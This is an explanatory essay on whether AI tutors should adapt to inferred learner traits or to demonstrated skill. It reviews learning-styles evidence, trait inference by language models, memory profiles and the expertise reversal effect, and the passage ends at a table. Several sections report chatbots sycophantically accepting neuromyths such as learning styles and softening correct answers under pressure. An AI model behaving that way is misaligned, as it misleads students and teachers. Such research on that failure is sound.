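# Should AI tutors personalize on inferred learner traits?

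## What a tutor can know about a student

An AI tutor is software that sets tasks, explains and gives feedback to one student at a time. Researchers have built such programs since the late 1960s, and most now use a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Nearly all AI tutors personalize, meaning they treat students differently, but what they should base this on is disputed. A tutor can adapt to what a student has shown they can do, or to a guess about what kind of student they are, such as a visual learner, a slow learner, an anxious student or a child from a poor family.

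Suppose two students, Lena and Sam, both write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, making the common mistake of adding the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Lena's tutor has a record of her recent answers, and she has missed most of the questions on equivalent fractions. The tutor reviews why 1/2 equals 3/6, then lets her redo the sum in sixths. Sam's tutor has no record of his work on fractions, only a note that he is not good with numbers, saved weeks ago after a chat about a parking form. So it gives him a short, soothing explanation, does the sum for him and offers an easier problem. Sam may have needed the same help as Lena, or he may have slipped, but the tutor can't tell which from a note that has nothing to do with fractions.

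### Four kinds of information

*Demonstrated skill* is what a student's recent answers show they can do on a specific kind of task, such as Lena's record on equivalent fractions. *What the student says* covers goals, interests, exam dates and any disability they choose to disclose. *Passing states* are conditions like being tired, stuck or distracted, which a tutor may read from a run of blank answers or may ask about. An *inferred trait* is a lasting characteristic that the system attributes to a student who never stated it, such as a learning style (a supposed preference for pictures over words, for example), general ability, personality or ethnic background.

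A good way to tell these entries apart is by what would make the system drop them. A few correct answers should remove "weak on equivalent fractions". The student can withdraw or correct a goal. Tiredness passes by itself, usually overnight. Nothing similar removes an inferred trait, because no particular answer counts against it, and the trait also affects tasks the student has never tried. Sam's note has both problems. He made a remark about paperwork, and the software turned it into a trait by applying it to all numbers and all later lessons.

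Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026), in *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics*, make one distinction rather than three. They call a variable state-like if it shifts with the situation and allows adaptation from moment to moment, and trait-like if it is a fairly stable tendency that distinguishes one learner from another across contexts. They count momentary knowledge as a state, alongside mood and disengagement. This coarser division is useful for statistics, but it hides a difference that matters for teaching, because a tutor can respond to a gap in skill by teaching the skill but can't respond to tiredness that way.

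Tutoring software often doesn't distinguish between a student's knowledge and traits such as learning style. VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes the student model, the file a tutor keeps on each student, as a list of attributes, such as pieces of knowledge or learning styles, each with an estimated value. "Can find a common denominator" and "prefers diagrams" can be stored in the same format, and the program that picks the next exercise processes both the same way.

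Some evidence is hard to classify, and response time is the standard example. Practice makes people faster: in an example of VanLehn's, a student needs 50 seconds the first time they use a piece of knowledge, then 25, 12, 6 and 3. A slow answer on a well-practiced skill is therefore decent evidence of a gap in knowledge, but it may also come from a slow connection, a noisy kitchen or a careful temperament. Comparing a student's response times across tasks helps somewhat. Someone who is slow on fractions and quick on decimals probably has trouble with fractions, while a delay on every page, even those that only need a click, suggests a slow connection. Carefulness is harder to isolate because it also slows a student across tasks, and a tutor that mistakes it for weakness will give easy work to a student who was checking their answers.

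The same problem arises when students "game" a tutor by guessing until something works or clicking through the hints to the solution. The cause could be the student's character or the lesson. Borchers and colleagues cite a study by Baker that compared these explanations and found strong evidence that the lesson mattered more than stable differences between students. Later work has combined both to get better estimates.

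Other systems estimate something close to a skill from evidence that has little to do with that skill. *ExPerT* (2026) is a method for estimating how much a person knows about a subject, partly from how they type. One version of its prompt gives a language model a summary of the user's keystrokes and asks for an expertise level, which then determines how complex the answer will be. If the level is based on typing alone, a student can't change it by answering a question correctly, so it belongs with the inferred traits even though it is called expertise.

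Mixed profiles are also common. In *Who Am I?* (2026), a language model writes student profiles to help predict how each student will respond in a tutoring dialogue. One profile contains scores by topic (0 of 2 on naming shapes, 1 of 1 on averages), an entry for misconceptions, and a remark on the student's lower-case messages and texting-style spellings. The scores reflect demonstrated skill, though a single question on averages is weak evidence. The remark on style is useful enough for prediction, but it would also give a tutor a hint about the student's age and background.

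### The two decisions

VanLehn describes a tutoring system as two nested loops. The outer loop picks the next task. The inner loop runs once for each step the student takes within a task and determines whether to mark the step right or wrong, explain the particular error, offer a hint, or say nothing.

He lists four ways of running the outer loop. The student can choose tasks from a menu, or the tasks can come in a fixed order. The tutor can keep the student in a unit until they have mastered it. In the most elaborate design, the tutor estimates the student's mastery of each piece of knowledge and looks for a task with the right mix of mastered and unmastered pieces, such as a problem that needs many the student has mastered and just two they have not.

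A tutor can use information about a student at either point. Sam's note changed both the help he got with the sum and the problem he got next. If the note is wrong, the easier problem is the worse error. A bad hint wastes a few minutes, but a student who sees only easy problems gets no chance to show that they can do hard ones.

### How a language model picks up traits

Older tutoring systems stored only what their designers chose to record, so a system without a field for gender could not use a student's gender. A language model instead bases each reply on all the text it is given, and it learned from writing in which names, spellings and hobbies correlate with age, sex, class and ethnicity. A trait can therefore shape an explanation even though nobody entered it and no file records it.

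Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, ran 14,000 scripted conversations through three open models. In each, a simulated user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some neutral and some stereotypically linked to a group. The researchers used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a given attribute from the numbers inside a model, to find how the models represented the user. When the user gave no information about themselves, stereotyped topics were enough to shift that representation, most clearly for gender and race. For some groups, this happened even after the user had stated an identity that contradicted the stereotype. For example, one model represented a user who had said he was a man as a woman when he asked about clothing design. The models were small and are now about two years old, so the rates may not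 carry over to current ones, but the mechanism of inferring traits from topics is general.

A tutor can also infer traits from a student's name or dialect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) notes that some chatbots ask for a user's name and that ChatGPT can store it in memory, and reports statistical differences in ChatGPT's answers when the researchers varied the name. *EduFair-Bench* (2026) found that names alone could change how AI tutors taught. For dialect, *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) put the same questions to seven older models in Standard American and African American English. The models gave less accurate answers and simpler explanations to the questions in African American English.

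Stored profiles can also turn a guess from one conversation into a premise of later ones. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) had simulated users mention during an unrelated chat, such as one about organizing a garage, that they got anxious and were hopeless with numbers and forms. When the models wrote their own memory notes, three of the five recorded the remark every time, a fourth did so 99 percent of the time, and the fifth 78 percent. One model wrote that the user "gets anxious easily and finds numbers and forms difficult" and advised using reassuring language. Four of the five models left out important information somewhat more often in later answers on other subjects. However, when Cahyono compared these with answers after the same chat without the remark, the increase was clear in only one model. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that models generalize from such remarks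 than that doing so harms later answers.

Models also often make claims about a person that the evidence doesn't support. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave twelve models three facts about each of 150 fictional people and set them personal writing tasks, such as choosing a gift or describing the person's apartment. A separate model, checked against a human rater, then judged every claim about the person. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 percent of claims went beyond the evidence. Most of these were fabrications, and a minority were stereotypes. The rate was 59 percent for describing the apartment, which is nearly impossible to do from three facts without inventing details, and 27 percent for choosing a gift. A tutor explaining fractions has less reason to invent details. A small trial with two fictional people is more worrying for tutoring. Nine of the twelve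 models kept adding inferred attributes to memory at a steady rate, and those that added them fastest rarely removed any, partly because the prompt had told the models to preserve earlier entries.

A chatbot can show users its guesses about them. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) presents TalkTuner, an interface that displays a chatbot's running estimate of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage beside each. The user can pin the correct value and have the chatbot rewrite its answer.

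### What current systems record

Khan Academy, a nonprofit with a large free practice site, runs a tutor called Khanmigo. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes live experiments in which the company gave Khanmigo three kinds of information about a student's demonstrated skill: their mastery level on the current skill, their level on the prerequisite skills, and a summary of their recent attempts. The levels are based directly on the student's answers. A student who gets under 70 percent right in practice is at "attempted", one who gets 70 percent or more is "familiar", and one who gets a perfect set is "proficient".

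In one example from the experiment on prerequisites, a student working on two-digit multiplication writes "help, I don't know how to do this". The ordinary tutor goes to step one and asks for 30 times 40. The tutor with the prerequisite record suggests a review, works through 23 times 14 in parts and then invites the student back to the original problem. Students who had this version got the next question right, without help, 2.74 percent more often, with a margin of error of 2.46. The summary of recent attempts was associated with a gain of 3.37 percent, with a margin of error of 3.79, so there may have been no gain.

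ChatGPT's study mode draws on a wider mix of information. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes lessons tailored to the student's level, based on questions about their skill and memory of earlier chats. The current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, gives learning goals, past topics and "preferred explanation style" as examples of what memory may hold. The student may have stated that preference by asking for diagrams, or the model may have inferred it from one request for a picture, which is a step toward assigning them a learning style. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, and may use the account name. Users can read and correct a summary of what memory holds, though the summary omits some details, and study mode still works with memory switched off.

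OpenAI also deliberately infers one trait, whether a user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates this from the age of the account, the hours of use, patterns of use over time and the age the user has given. The company uses the estimate to decide who gets the extra protections for teenagers, not to set the level of a lesson. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that an adult can verify their age to have the protections removed.

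Alpha School, a network of 46 private schools in the United States, uses a system called TimeBack that sets lesson plans and assessments without a chatbot. Its chief learning scientist, Carl Hendrick, told Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, that the software records how long a student takes, whether they pause and whether they guess on multiple-choice questions, and combines this information over weeks and months. These observations start as evidence about a skill or a state. The combined record is still about a skill if the software uses it to send a student back to long division, but it becomes a trait if it is used to label the student a guesser. The school reports exceptional results, which nobody outside it has verified.

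### Measuring a gain

Arguments about what information a tutor should use depend on how much each kind adds to learning. Researchers usually report these gains as an *effect size* (*d* or *g*), which is the difference between two groups' average results divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If scores on a fractions test have a standard deviation of 10 points, and students with a tutor average 65 while students without one average 60, the effect size is 5/10, or 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, the average tutored student does better than about 69 percent of the untutored ones.

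*Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, by Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson, cites Benjamin Bloom's famous 1984 estimate that personal human tutoring can raise achievement by as much as two standard deviations. A gain of that size would put the average tutored student above roughly 98 percent of untutored students. Later comparisons found much smaller gains, about equal for human tutors and for software that responds to each step of a student's work. Khan Academy's percentages count correct next answers, so they do not convert directly into effect sizes.

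### Three positions

One position is that a tutor should use no inferred traits, only demonstrated skill, what the student says and passing states. A deaf student who asks for captions gets them, and a student who seems stuck gets a hint, but the system doesn't infer what sort of person they are. This lets the student contest everything the tutor uses, either by saying so or by answering the next question. The position is hard to enforce with a language model, which can infer a trait from a name or a hobby even after the trait is deleted from a database. Enforcing it takes technical work, such as withholding names or correcting the model's internal representation of the user, as Neplenbroek and colleagues did with their probes.

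A stricter position is that the tutor should use only the skills a student has demonstrated. Its defenders can point out that answers to fractions questions are the only direct evidence about fractions, and that personal details do not reliably improve a reply. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators preferred chatbot answers that drew on memory of the user in 38.7 percent of comparisons, and answers that did not in 41.9 percent. They were judging chat, not learning, and the result varied between models. But under this rule the tutor must ignore a student who says they are dyslexic, cannot tell whether a student has lost a skill or is having a bad evening, and has no information about a new student who hasn't answered any questions.

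The permissive position is to use any trait that helps and to audit the results. Borchers and colleagues argue carefully for a version of this. They note that conscientiousness predicts academic performance beyond what cognitive ability does, and they would let such traits guide the timing, framing and pacing of support. They exclude demographic characteristics, and they ask for validated questionnaires where possible and for tests that researchers specify in advance. They also recognize that prediction is the wrong standard for choosing traits. A trait can predict grades very well and still be useless to a tutor. It is useful only if it helps the tutor judge whether this student would learn more from a different kind of help.

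Evidence of that sort is scarce. *PATS* (Rooein et al., 2026) matches tutoring strategies to students' personalities, but its students are simulated, each with a single personality. Rooein and colleagues call for work with teachers and schools to find out whether real students learn more. Borchers and colleagues concede that no study in their field has yet measured a trait properly, tested whether it changes who benefits, and then adapted the support to it.

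## Matching teaching to learning style, interest or personality

Learning style is the inferred trait researchers have tested most. The *matching hypothesis* is that students learn more when teaching fits their style. On this view, a "visual learner" should get diagrams, an "auditory learner" a spoken explanation and a "kinesthetic learner" objects to handle. Psychologists have worked out what evidence would support the hypothesis, and the same test applies to interests and personality.

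### When sorting students pays

Suppose a tutor can explain fractions with pictures or with audio, and half its students are visual learners and half are auditory learners. A researcher gives pictures to a random half of each group and audio to the rest, and then everyone takes the same test. The average scores might look like this:

| | Pictures | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 76 | 66 |
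| Auditory learners | 66 | 70 |

Statisticians call it a *crossover interaction* when one method is better for one type of student and another method is better for another type. Sorting students helps in this case. The average is 71 if everyone gets pictures, 68 if everyone gets audio, and 73 if each group gets its better method.

That is only 2 points more than pictures for everyone, and the tutor has to label students correctly to get it. A visual learner mislabeled as auditory loses 10 points and an auditory learner mislabeled as visual loses 4, an average of 7. The tutor therefore has to label more than five students in seven correctly to do better than pictures for everyone, and random guessing would get only about half right.

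Now swap the two scores of the auditory learners:

| | Pictures | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Visual learners | 76 | 66 |
| Auditory learners | 70 | 66 |

Pictures still help the two groups by different amounts, 10 points for visual learners and only 4 for auditory learners. But pictures are better for both, so the tutor doesn't need the labels. The average score is 73 if everyone gets pictures and 71 with matching, because matching teaches auditory learners without them.

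Pooling the groups in the second table can easily mislead a researcher. Students who got the method that matched their label averaged 71, and those who got the other method averaged 68. If the standard deviation is 10, that is an effect size of 0.3 in favor of matching, even though giving everyone pictures works better. The pooled effect is positive only because visual learners gain more from pictures than auditory learners lose without them.

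### Cronbach's question and Pashler's criteria

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach called for this kind of evidence, urging researchers to study whether the effects of teaching depended on students' aptitudes. In 1977 he and Richard Snow reviewed the attempts and found that they had not been very successful, partly because the lessons were too short.

In *Learning Styles*, Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008) set four criteria for testing whether matching teaching to learning style works. Researchers must divide students into groups by learning style, then randomly assign the students in each group to one of at least two teaching methods. All students must take the same test. The method that works best for one group must differ from the method that works best for another.

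The criteria are lenient in some ways. A study would meet them even if visual learners did best with words and verbal learners did best with pictures, since a teacher could still use the finding. It would also meet them if one group outscored the other whatever the method, as long as each group did best with a different method. In a footnote, Pashler and colleagues accept that sorting students might be worthwhile even without this crossover, if a method helps one group and does nothing for the other. A school could then save money by giving an expensive program only to the students who gain from it.

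People do have learning preferences, and their answers to style questionnaires are fairly stable from one day to the next. But a preference doesn't show that someone learns more from teaching that matches it. In a study by Massa and Mayer, college students' stated preferences predicted whether they would choose text or pictures as extra help in an electronics lesson, but had almost no relation to their measured abilities with words and images. *The Problem with "Learning Styles"*, in *Scientific American*, describes a study in which nearly 70 percent of students did not use study techniques that fit their own questionnaire results.

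Pashler and colleagues searched a literature of several thousand articles and found one study, by Sternberg and colleagues, that arguably met their criteria. Sternberg's team tested 324 gifted high school students for analytical, creative and practical ability, picked out 112 who were clearly strongest in one of the three, and randomly assigned them to different versions of a summer psychology course. Students whose version matched their strength did better on two of the three kinds of assessment. Pashler and colleagues found this unconvincing because the result appeared only in heavily processed scores, and only after Sternberg's team had removed outliers for unspecified reasons. The teaching also didn't resemble any learning-style program that schools were buying.

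Other studies used a suitable design and found no benefit from matching. Massa and Mayer ran three experiments in which the help screens contained either extra text or diagrams. They separated verbal from visual learners in nearly 20 ways and found no evidence that the two groups needed different help. Cook and colleagues taught 123 medical residents, giving some the clinical problem first and others the background knowledge first. They wrongly predicted that "sensing" learners would do better with the problem first and "intuitive" learners with the knowledge first.

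The review found no adequate evidence for using learning styles in schools. But it warned against treating the whole idea as refuted, because researchers had never tested many of the versions on sale.

### What the experiments add up to

A 2024 meta-analysis pooled the results of 21 studies with 1,712 participants. Each study sorted people by a preferred sense or by a preference for words or pictures. On average, students whose teaching matched their preference did better than those whose teaching did not, by g = 0.31 (95 percent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.57). So critics who say that no evidence favors matching are wrong.

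However, some of this average comes from the pattern in the second table. In Rassaei's experiment, 62 people learning English read passages and could call up definitions of new words as text or audio. Across four tests, auditory learners scored about 2.2 standard deviations higher with audio than with text, and visual learners about 1.4 higher. Although audio was better for both groups, the experiment counts as an average benefit from matching of about 0.4. Cuevas and Dawson asked 183 students to remember 20 statements, either by visualizing them or by thinking about how to pronounce them. Visualizing was better for both groups, and by more for the auditory learners, which pulled the average down.

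The meta-analysis therefore also counted crossovers, where matched teaching was better for at least two styles. It found them in 11 of 42 outcome measures, or 26 percent. Any difference above zero counted, even in a study of fifth graders where matching helped verbal learners by 0.11 and visual learners by 0.08. If matching did nothing and chance decided each group's result, both groups would do better with matched teaching about a quarter of the time and both would do worse about as often. But matched teaching was worse for at least two styles in only four outcomes, and the gap between 11 and four is the best evidence for matching in these experiments.

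The evidence is still weak. The 11 crossovers came from seven studies, and the two with the largest effects had only 13 and 18 participants. The seven studies included fifth graders, trainee pilots and language students, and used several questionnaires, so it isn't clear what conditions would produce a crossover again. Only five of the 21 studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that rates education research. Most of the others fell short because they didn't report how reliable their tests were. The size of the effect did not clearly vary with study quality, though there may have been too few studies to detect a difference.

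The experiments were also too small to settle the question individually, with about 80 participants on average. When each student gets only one method, a researcher needs about 175 students per method for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. Testing two methods in two style groups would take about 700 students.

Students' expectations may also account for some of the benefit, since most studies asked students about their style shortly before teaching them. Moser and Zumbach tested this by giving students a style questionnaire and then telling them a made-up result. The students scored higher with materials that fit the made-up style, but not with materials that fit their real style.

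An AI tutor would also have to teach the kinds of students that most experimenters excluded. In 85 percent of the studies, researchers left out people whose questionnaire scores didn't place them clearly in one group. Rogowsky and colleagues kept 34 fifth graders in one study and excluded 73 who had no strong preference between listening and reading. The results don't show how to teach students like those 73.

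Other changes to a lesson work as well as matching or better. Dividing a lesson into parts that students work through at their own pace gives a gain of about 0.32. If a lesson has pictures, letting students hear the accompanying words instead of reading them gives about 0.70. Both methods use one version of the lesson for everyone, so they don't depend on a guess about the student.

### Why the figures differ

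John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary, in *Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), reviewed 17 earlier meta-analyses and found an effect of only d = 0.04 for studies of matching teaching to learning style. They separated these from correlational studies, which measure whether students' styles and achievement are related. The average correlation in those studies was 0.24, equivalent to an effect size of about 0.5.

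Combining studies that match teaching to learning styles with studies that correlate styles with achievement makes learning styles look much more useful than they are. In 2009, Hattie averaged eight meta-analyses and got d = 0.41, according to Evidence for Learning's *Learning styles*. Even then he attributed the positive results to researchers confusing styles with learning strategies. One questionnaire, for example, asks people whether they like to analyze things and break them down into parts when they learn. People who say yes may well get better grades, but probably because breaking things down is a good way to study. Teaching that strategy to everyone would make more sense than reserving it for people who already use it. Hattie told EducationHQ that research on styles has moved from matching toward such correlations, which he thinks helps explain why the idea has come back.

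The gap between 0.04 and 0.31 has other causes. The 2024 meta-analysis covered only learning styles based on the senses or on words versus pictures, while the older literature uses "learning style" for dozens of different schemes. Results in the 2024 meta-analysis ranged from a loss of 2.9 standard deviations to a gain of 2.6, so its average depends heavily on which studies are included. The lower end of its confidence interval, 0.05, is very close to Hattie and O'Leary's estimate.

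Teachers can find conflicting answers on whether learning styles work. McGill (2025), in *Learning Styles*, compares Hattie and O'Leary's review, which covered 105,024 people, with another recent meta-analysis that concluded that learning styles work. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that estimates how many months of progress different teaching methods add, gives no estimate for learning styles because no study met its criteria in its October 2025 review. Only three of the 21 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis were of schoolchildren.

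### What defenders can still say

One defense of matching is that styles are real. The essay *Science / Fiction*, on Stephen Downes's education site, objects to critics who compare believers in learning styles to believers in UFOs, and cites academic work by Li-Fang Zhang and Maria Kozhevnikov that treats styles as real differences between people. The critics can accept this, because people can differ consistently in how they prefer to think and still learn fractions best from the same explanation.

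Another defense of learning styles is that teachers who try to cover several styles often see students do better. *Einstein's Beams and Feynman's Colors* (2025) attributes the improvement to variety and hands-on activity, which hold people's attention. Almost anyone who has sat through hours of lectures will perk up when given something to handle. An AI tutor can provide this variety without labeling anyone, by offering a diagram along with the explanation and then asking the student to try a problem.

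Language models have also weakened the cost objection. In 2008, one style test cost about $5 per student and a basic training program for teachers cost $1,225, and someone still had to prepare separate lessons. A chatbot can rewrite an explanation in seconds. A defender of matching could argue that if it is nearly free, even a tiny average gain makes it worthwhile.

Besides costing money, matching can harm students. In the second table, auditory learners scored 4 points lower with matched teaching because they no longer got the pictures. A student who believes they can learn only by listening may also avoid practicing with diagrams or text, and style labels can lower teachers' expectations. A tutor can meet most students' wishes without these risks. If Lena asks for a diagram of 1/2 + 1/3, the tutor can draw one without saving a note that she is a visual learner.

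### Where the idea came from

In *The Long Origins of the Visual, Auditory, and Kinesthetic Learning Style Typology* (2023), the historian Thomas Fallace traces the labels to research on mental imagery and word recall in the 1910s. From the 1920s to the 1950s, researchers used the same distinctions in remedial reading lessons for children with learning disabilities. In the 1960s the labels entered the debate about teaching in poor city neighborhoods, and formal style questionnaires followed in the 1970s.

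In the 1960s, the educators who promoted learning styles wanted to reach Black children in inner cities, whose culture they regarded as deficient. When researchers later developed questionnaires for mostly white children, they dropped the racial language, and people in the field soon forgot this history. But the idea of a distinct "Black learning style" persisted, and Fallace traces it from 1960 to 2003 in *Herman Witkin and the Rise and Fall of the Black Learning Style Idea* (2024). In *You Are Not a Kinesthetic Learner* (2025), he argues that schools used research on styles to justify a reduced curriculum for many Black and Latine students.

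This history shows how a label that sounds neutral can become a reason to teach some children less, though it isn't evidence against the matching hypothesis. This matters for AI tutors because a language model can infer a student's background from a name or dialect. If it then labels the student a "hands-on learner", that label could really be a guess about the student's ethnicity.

### Style matching in chatbots

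A tutor built on a language model can match a learning style without a questionnaire if a student or teacher mentions one. Some products also store something close to a style, such as the "preferred explanation style" in OpenAI's examples of what ChatGPT may remember.

*Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior* (Richter, Spitzer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots accept 20 neuromyths, which are common false beliefs about the brain and learning. One was the matching hypothesis, which 93 percent of British and 96 percent of Dutch teachers had accepted in an earlier survey. The researchers put each myth to free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o, from May 2024), DeepSeek and Gemini (both from February 2025), and asked every question 14 times.

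When asked directly whether a myth was true, the chatbots were wrong 26 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 40 to 60 percent for teachers in most earlier studies. The researchers then rewrote the myths as requests from someone who already believed them. For learning styles, a teacher asked for resources to raise the achievement of "my visual learners". The chatbots failed to point out the false belief in 51 to 66 percent of these cases. Asking them to use scientific evidence helped only a little, but when the user also asked them to correct unsupported assumptions, the failure rate fell to between 14 and 24 percent.

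Richter and colleagues attribute the failures to sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. The percentages cover all 20 myths, so the rate for learning styles alone may differ, and the models are now at least about two years old. Still, a company could easily add the request to correct false assumptions to its tutor's standing instructions, so that students would benefit without having to know which of their assumptions are false.

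Koopman and Zuccon (2025) also found that a user's wording affects the answer. In *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, they asked four models about 50 popular myths, such as the idea that people are left-brained or right-brained. With a neutral question, the models accepted 8 to 24 percent of the myths. They generally accepted more when the user began with "I truly believe". Koopman and Zuccon also had each model write a passage in favor of a myth and then gave it that passage as a source. Three models then accepted 41 to 65 percent of the myths, while the fourth accepted 4 percent. A tutor that draws on a teacher's uploaded materials could have the same problem if those materials assume that learning styles are real.

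Pressure can soften a correct answer too. In an example from *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), a test of how models respond to bad arguments, a persuader insists that matching teaching to learning styles works. The model answers that there is little evidence for this, and the persuader then claims that a Stanford lab uses learning styles to train chief executives. The model still recommends a range of teaching methods, but it also mentions possible benefits and an "ongoing debate". This single exchange doesn't show how often models soften their answers, but a student or parent could easily take the second answer as permission to use matching.

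Even when a model accepts a label, it may not teach any differently. *Learning Context Matters* (2026) points out that much research on language-model tutors assumes that a model will personalize once it has information about the learner, often without checking whether the information changes the tutor's lesson plan. A tutor could tell a "visual learner" to "picture a pizza" and then give the same explanation it gives everyone else. This would be harmless but wouldn't help the student learn, and a company could still advertise it as personalization.

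### Interests

A tutor that chooses examples to suit a student's interests is matching, even if the student mentioned those interests and the tutor didn't infer them, so the same standard applies. Suppose Lena likes football and Sam likes cooking. The tutor could teach fractions to Lena with distances on a football field and to Sam with recipes. Matching would help if football fans learned more from the football lesson and cooks learned more from the recipes, as measured by a test that mentioned neither football nor cooking.

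The result could easily look like the second table instead, because recipes are full of halves and thirds, while fractions come up less naturally in football. If recipes taught fractions better to everyone, including football fans, the tutor should use recipes for everyone.

Matching problems to a student's interests may get them to start a problem they would have skipped, and it may make the problem easier to understand. In a fractions problem about football, a fan already knows how long the field is and can concentrate on the fraction. But the interest a new example sparks tends to fade unless the student also comes to care about the subject, so a gain on the first day is poor evidence of a gain over a term.

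Interesting but irrelevant details can also hinder learning, and removing them from lessons improves it by about 0.33 standard deviations, roughly as much as style matching appeared to add. So it matters how the tutor uses Lena's interest in football. Asking what fraction of the field a team still has to cover makes football part of the problem, but a story about a famous player before 1/2 + 1/3 is a distraction that she may remember better than the method.

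A fair trial would need at least three versions of the lesson: one that uses the student's own interest, one that uses another student's interest, and a plain one. If researchers only compared football problems with plain problems, they couldn't tell whether football fans benefited because the story matched their interest or whether any story would have helped. The test would have to include fraction problems with no story, and part of it should be given weeks later.

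A tutor doesn't need strong evidence to use a stated interest in an occasional example, though. A wrong guess does little harm, and the student can see it and object. Making every problem about football because Lena mentioned it once would be harder to justify.

### Personality and inferred profiles

The most-studied personality trait in this literature is *locus of control*, whether people think their successes and failures depend on their own actions (an internal locus) or on outside factors (an external locus). Researchers usually predict that students with an internal locus learn more when they have freedom, and those with an external locus learn more when a teacher guides them closely.

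Several small trials partly support matching teaching to students' locus of control. Horak and Horak taught a two-week geometry unit to 102 college students training to be elementary school teachers. Some classes learned a rule and then applied it, while others got only examples. On basic questions, students with an external locus of control did better with rules, and those with an internal one did better with examples alone. This crossover was only marginally significant. McLeod and Adams ran three similar experiments and found a significant crossover in just one, on a test right after the lessons but not on a test several weeks later.

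Janicki and Peterson got a clearer result with grade school students learning fractions. They combined locus of control with attitudes toward math, and found that the 36 percent who took the most responsibility for their learning did better in small groups than in closely guided lessons. These students still did better on a later test. The method made no difference for the others. This result doesn't justify sorting students, because small groups helped some and were no worse for the rest. Unless small groups cost more, a school could use them for everyone.

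Pashler and colleagues call the evidence on locus of control modest, and it is unclear which part of the teaching made the difference. In some trials the lessons with less guidance also had more group work, and in others they had fewer questions to the teacher. Students could therefore have gained from working with classmates, which a one-to-one AI tutor doesn't offer.

The simulated students in *PATS* can't replace trials with real ones. If the language model simulates anxious students on the assumption that they like gentle hints, those simulated students will probably do well with gentle hints, whether or not real ones would. The simulation can check that a tutor follows its own rules, but the students' answers depend on the same assumptions that a trial should test.

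Inferring a profile from chat adds another source of error. In the first table, matching is worthwhile only if the tutor mislabels no more than two students in seven. Sun and colleagues found that models often go beyond the evidence when they describe people. A company that wants to match on inferred traits should therefore first compare the model's guesses with results from a validated questionnaire, then check whether the remaining errors cancel out the gain.

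Ratings of chatbot answers, like those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, can't settle the question either, because a student may prefer the answer that sounds warmer or does more of the work for them. Pashler's third criterion requires a test of what students have learned.

A large tutoring company could run a proper trial fairly easily. It would give students a personality questionnaire, randomly assign each student to closely guided or freer help, later give everyone the same test, and report the results separately for each personality type. A service with many thousands of users would have no trouble finding 700 students. If one kind of help worked best for every type, the company could make it the default and delete the profiles.

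### General ability

Cronbach's successors mostly studied general ability. Their main prediction, which resembles the one about locus of control, is that students of lower ability need structured lessons, while students of higher ability learn more when free to work things out.

The best evidence for this kind of matching comes from Cramer, Post and Behr, who gave fourth graders four lessons on fraction tasks such as shading two-thirds of a shape. In one version, the teacher led the whole class through each example. In the other, students worked at their own pace with questions that guided them toward the idea. The researchers sorted the students by their scores on a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex ones. On the harder problems, low scorers did better in the teacher-led lessons, and high scorers did better at their own pace. After the teacher-led lessons, the low scorers slightly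 outscored the high scorers.

Other studies did not find this pattern. In Janicki and Peterson's two-week fractions lessons, general ability made no difference to which method worked better. Greene also found no interaction between ability and teaching method among fifth and sixth graders. Peterson, Janicki and Swing taught social studies to 146 ninth graders and got a partly opposite result. On multiple-choice questions, higher-ability students did better with lectures, while lower-ability students did better with freer methods such as researching a historical question. One possible reason is that lectures require students to take good notes and remember a lot, which may demand more of weaker students than the freer methods do.

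If low-ability students do better with more guidance in some subjects and less in others, a tutor can't use a general ability score alone to decide how much guidance to give. It would also have to identify which kind of lesson it was teaching.

Narrower measures have done better. Callender and McDaniel looked at how well college students connect what they read into a coherent whole, and had them read a psychology textbook chapter with or without questions inserted in the text. The questions helped weaker readers remember the points they covered. Stronger readers gained nothing from the questions and did worse on the rest of the material than similar readers without them. Pashler and colleagues warn that this was a single chapter in a laboratory, but they consider research on specific skills more promising than research on general ability. They also treat prior knowledge as an uncontroversial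 reason to teach people differently, which fits the *expertise reversal effect*, in which support that helps beginners stops helping, or hinders, students who know more.

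## Adapting to demonstrated skill

Students new to adding fractions usually learn more from a worked example, with every step written out, than from solving a problem themselves. Once they can find a common denominator, they learn more by solving problems alone, because a worked example makes them read through steps they already know. This pattern is called the expertise reversal effect, and in cases like this it gives a tutor a better reason than learning-styles research does to teach two students differently.

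### The crossover

One explanation is working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. New material quickly fills a beginner's working memory, so a teacher helps by cutting the task down to its essentials. An advanced student already has much of the material in long-term memory, which leaves more working memory free. Motivation may also matter, since support can make a beginner feel competent but make an advanced student feel less independent.

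Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, an article for teachers, summarizes Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support (d = 0.505), while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned more with low support (d = 0.428).

The scores in this table are invented, but the gaps between them fit those results if the standard deviation is 10:

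| | High support | Low support |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 65 | 60 |
| Advanced students | 76 | 80 |

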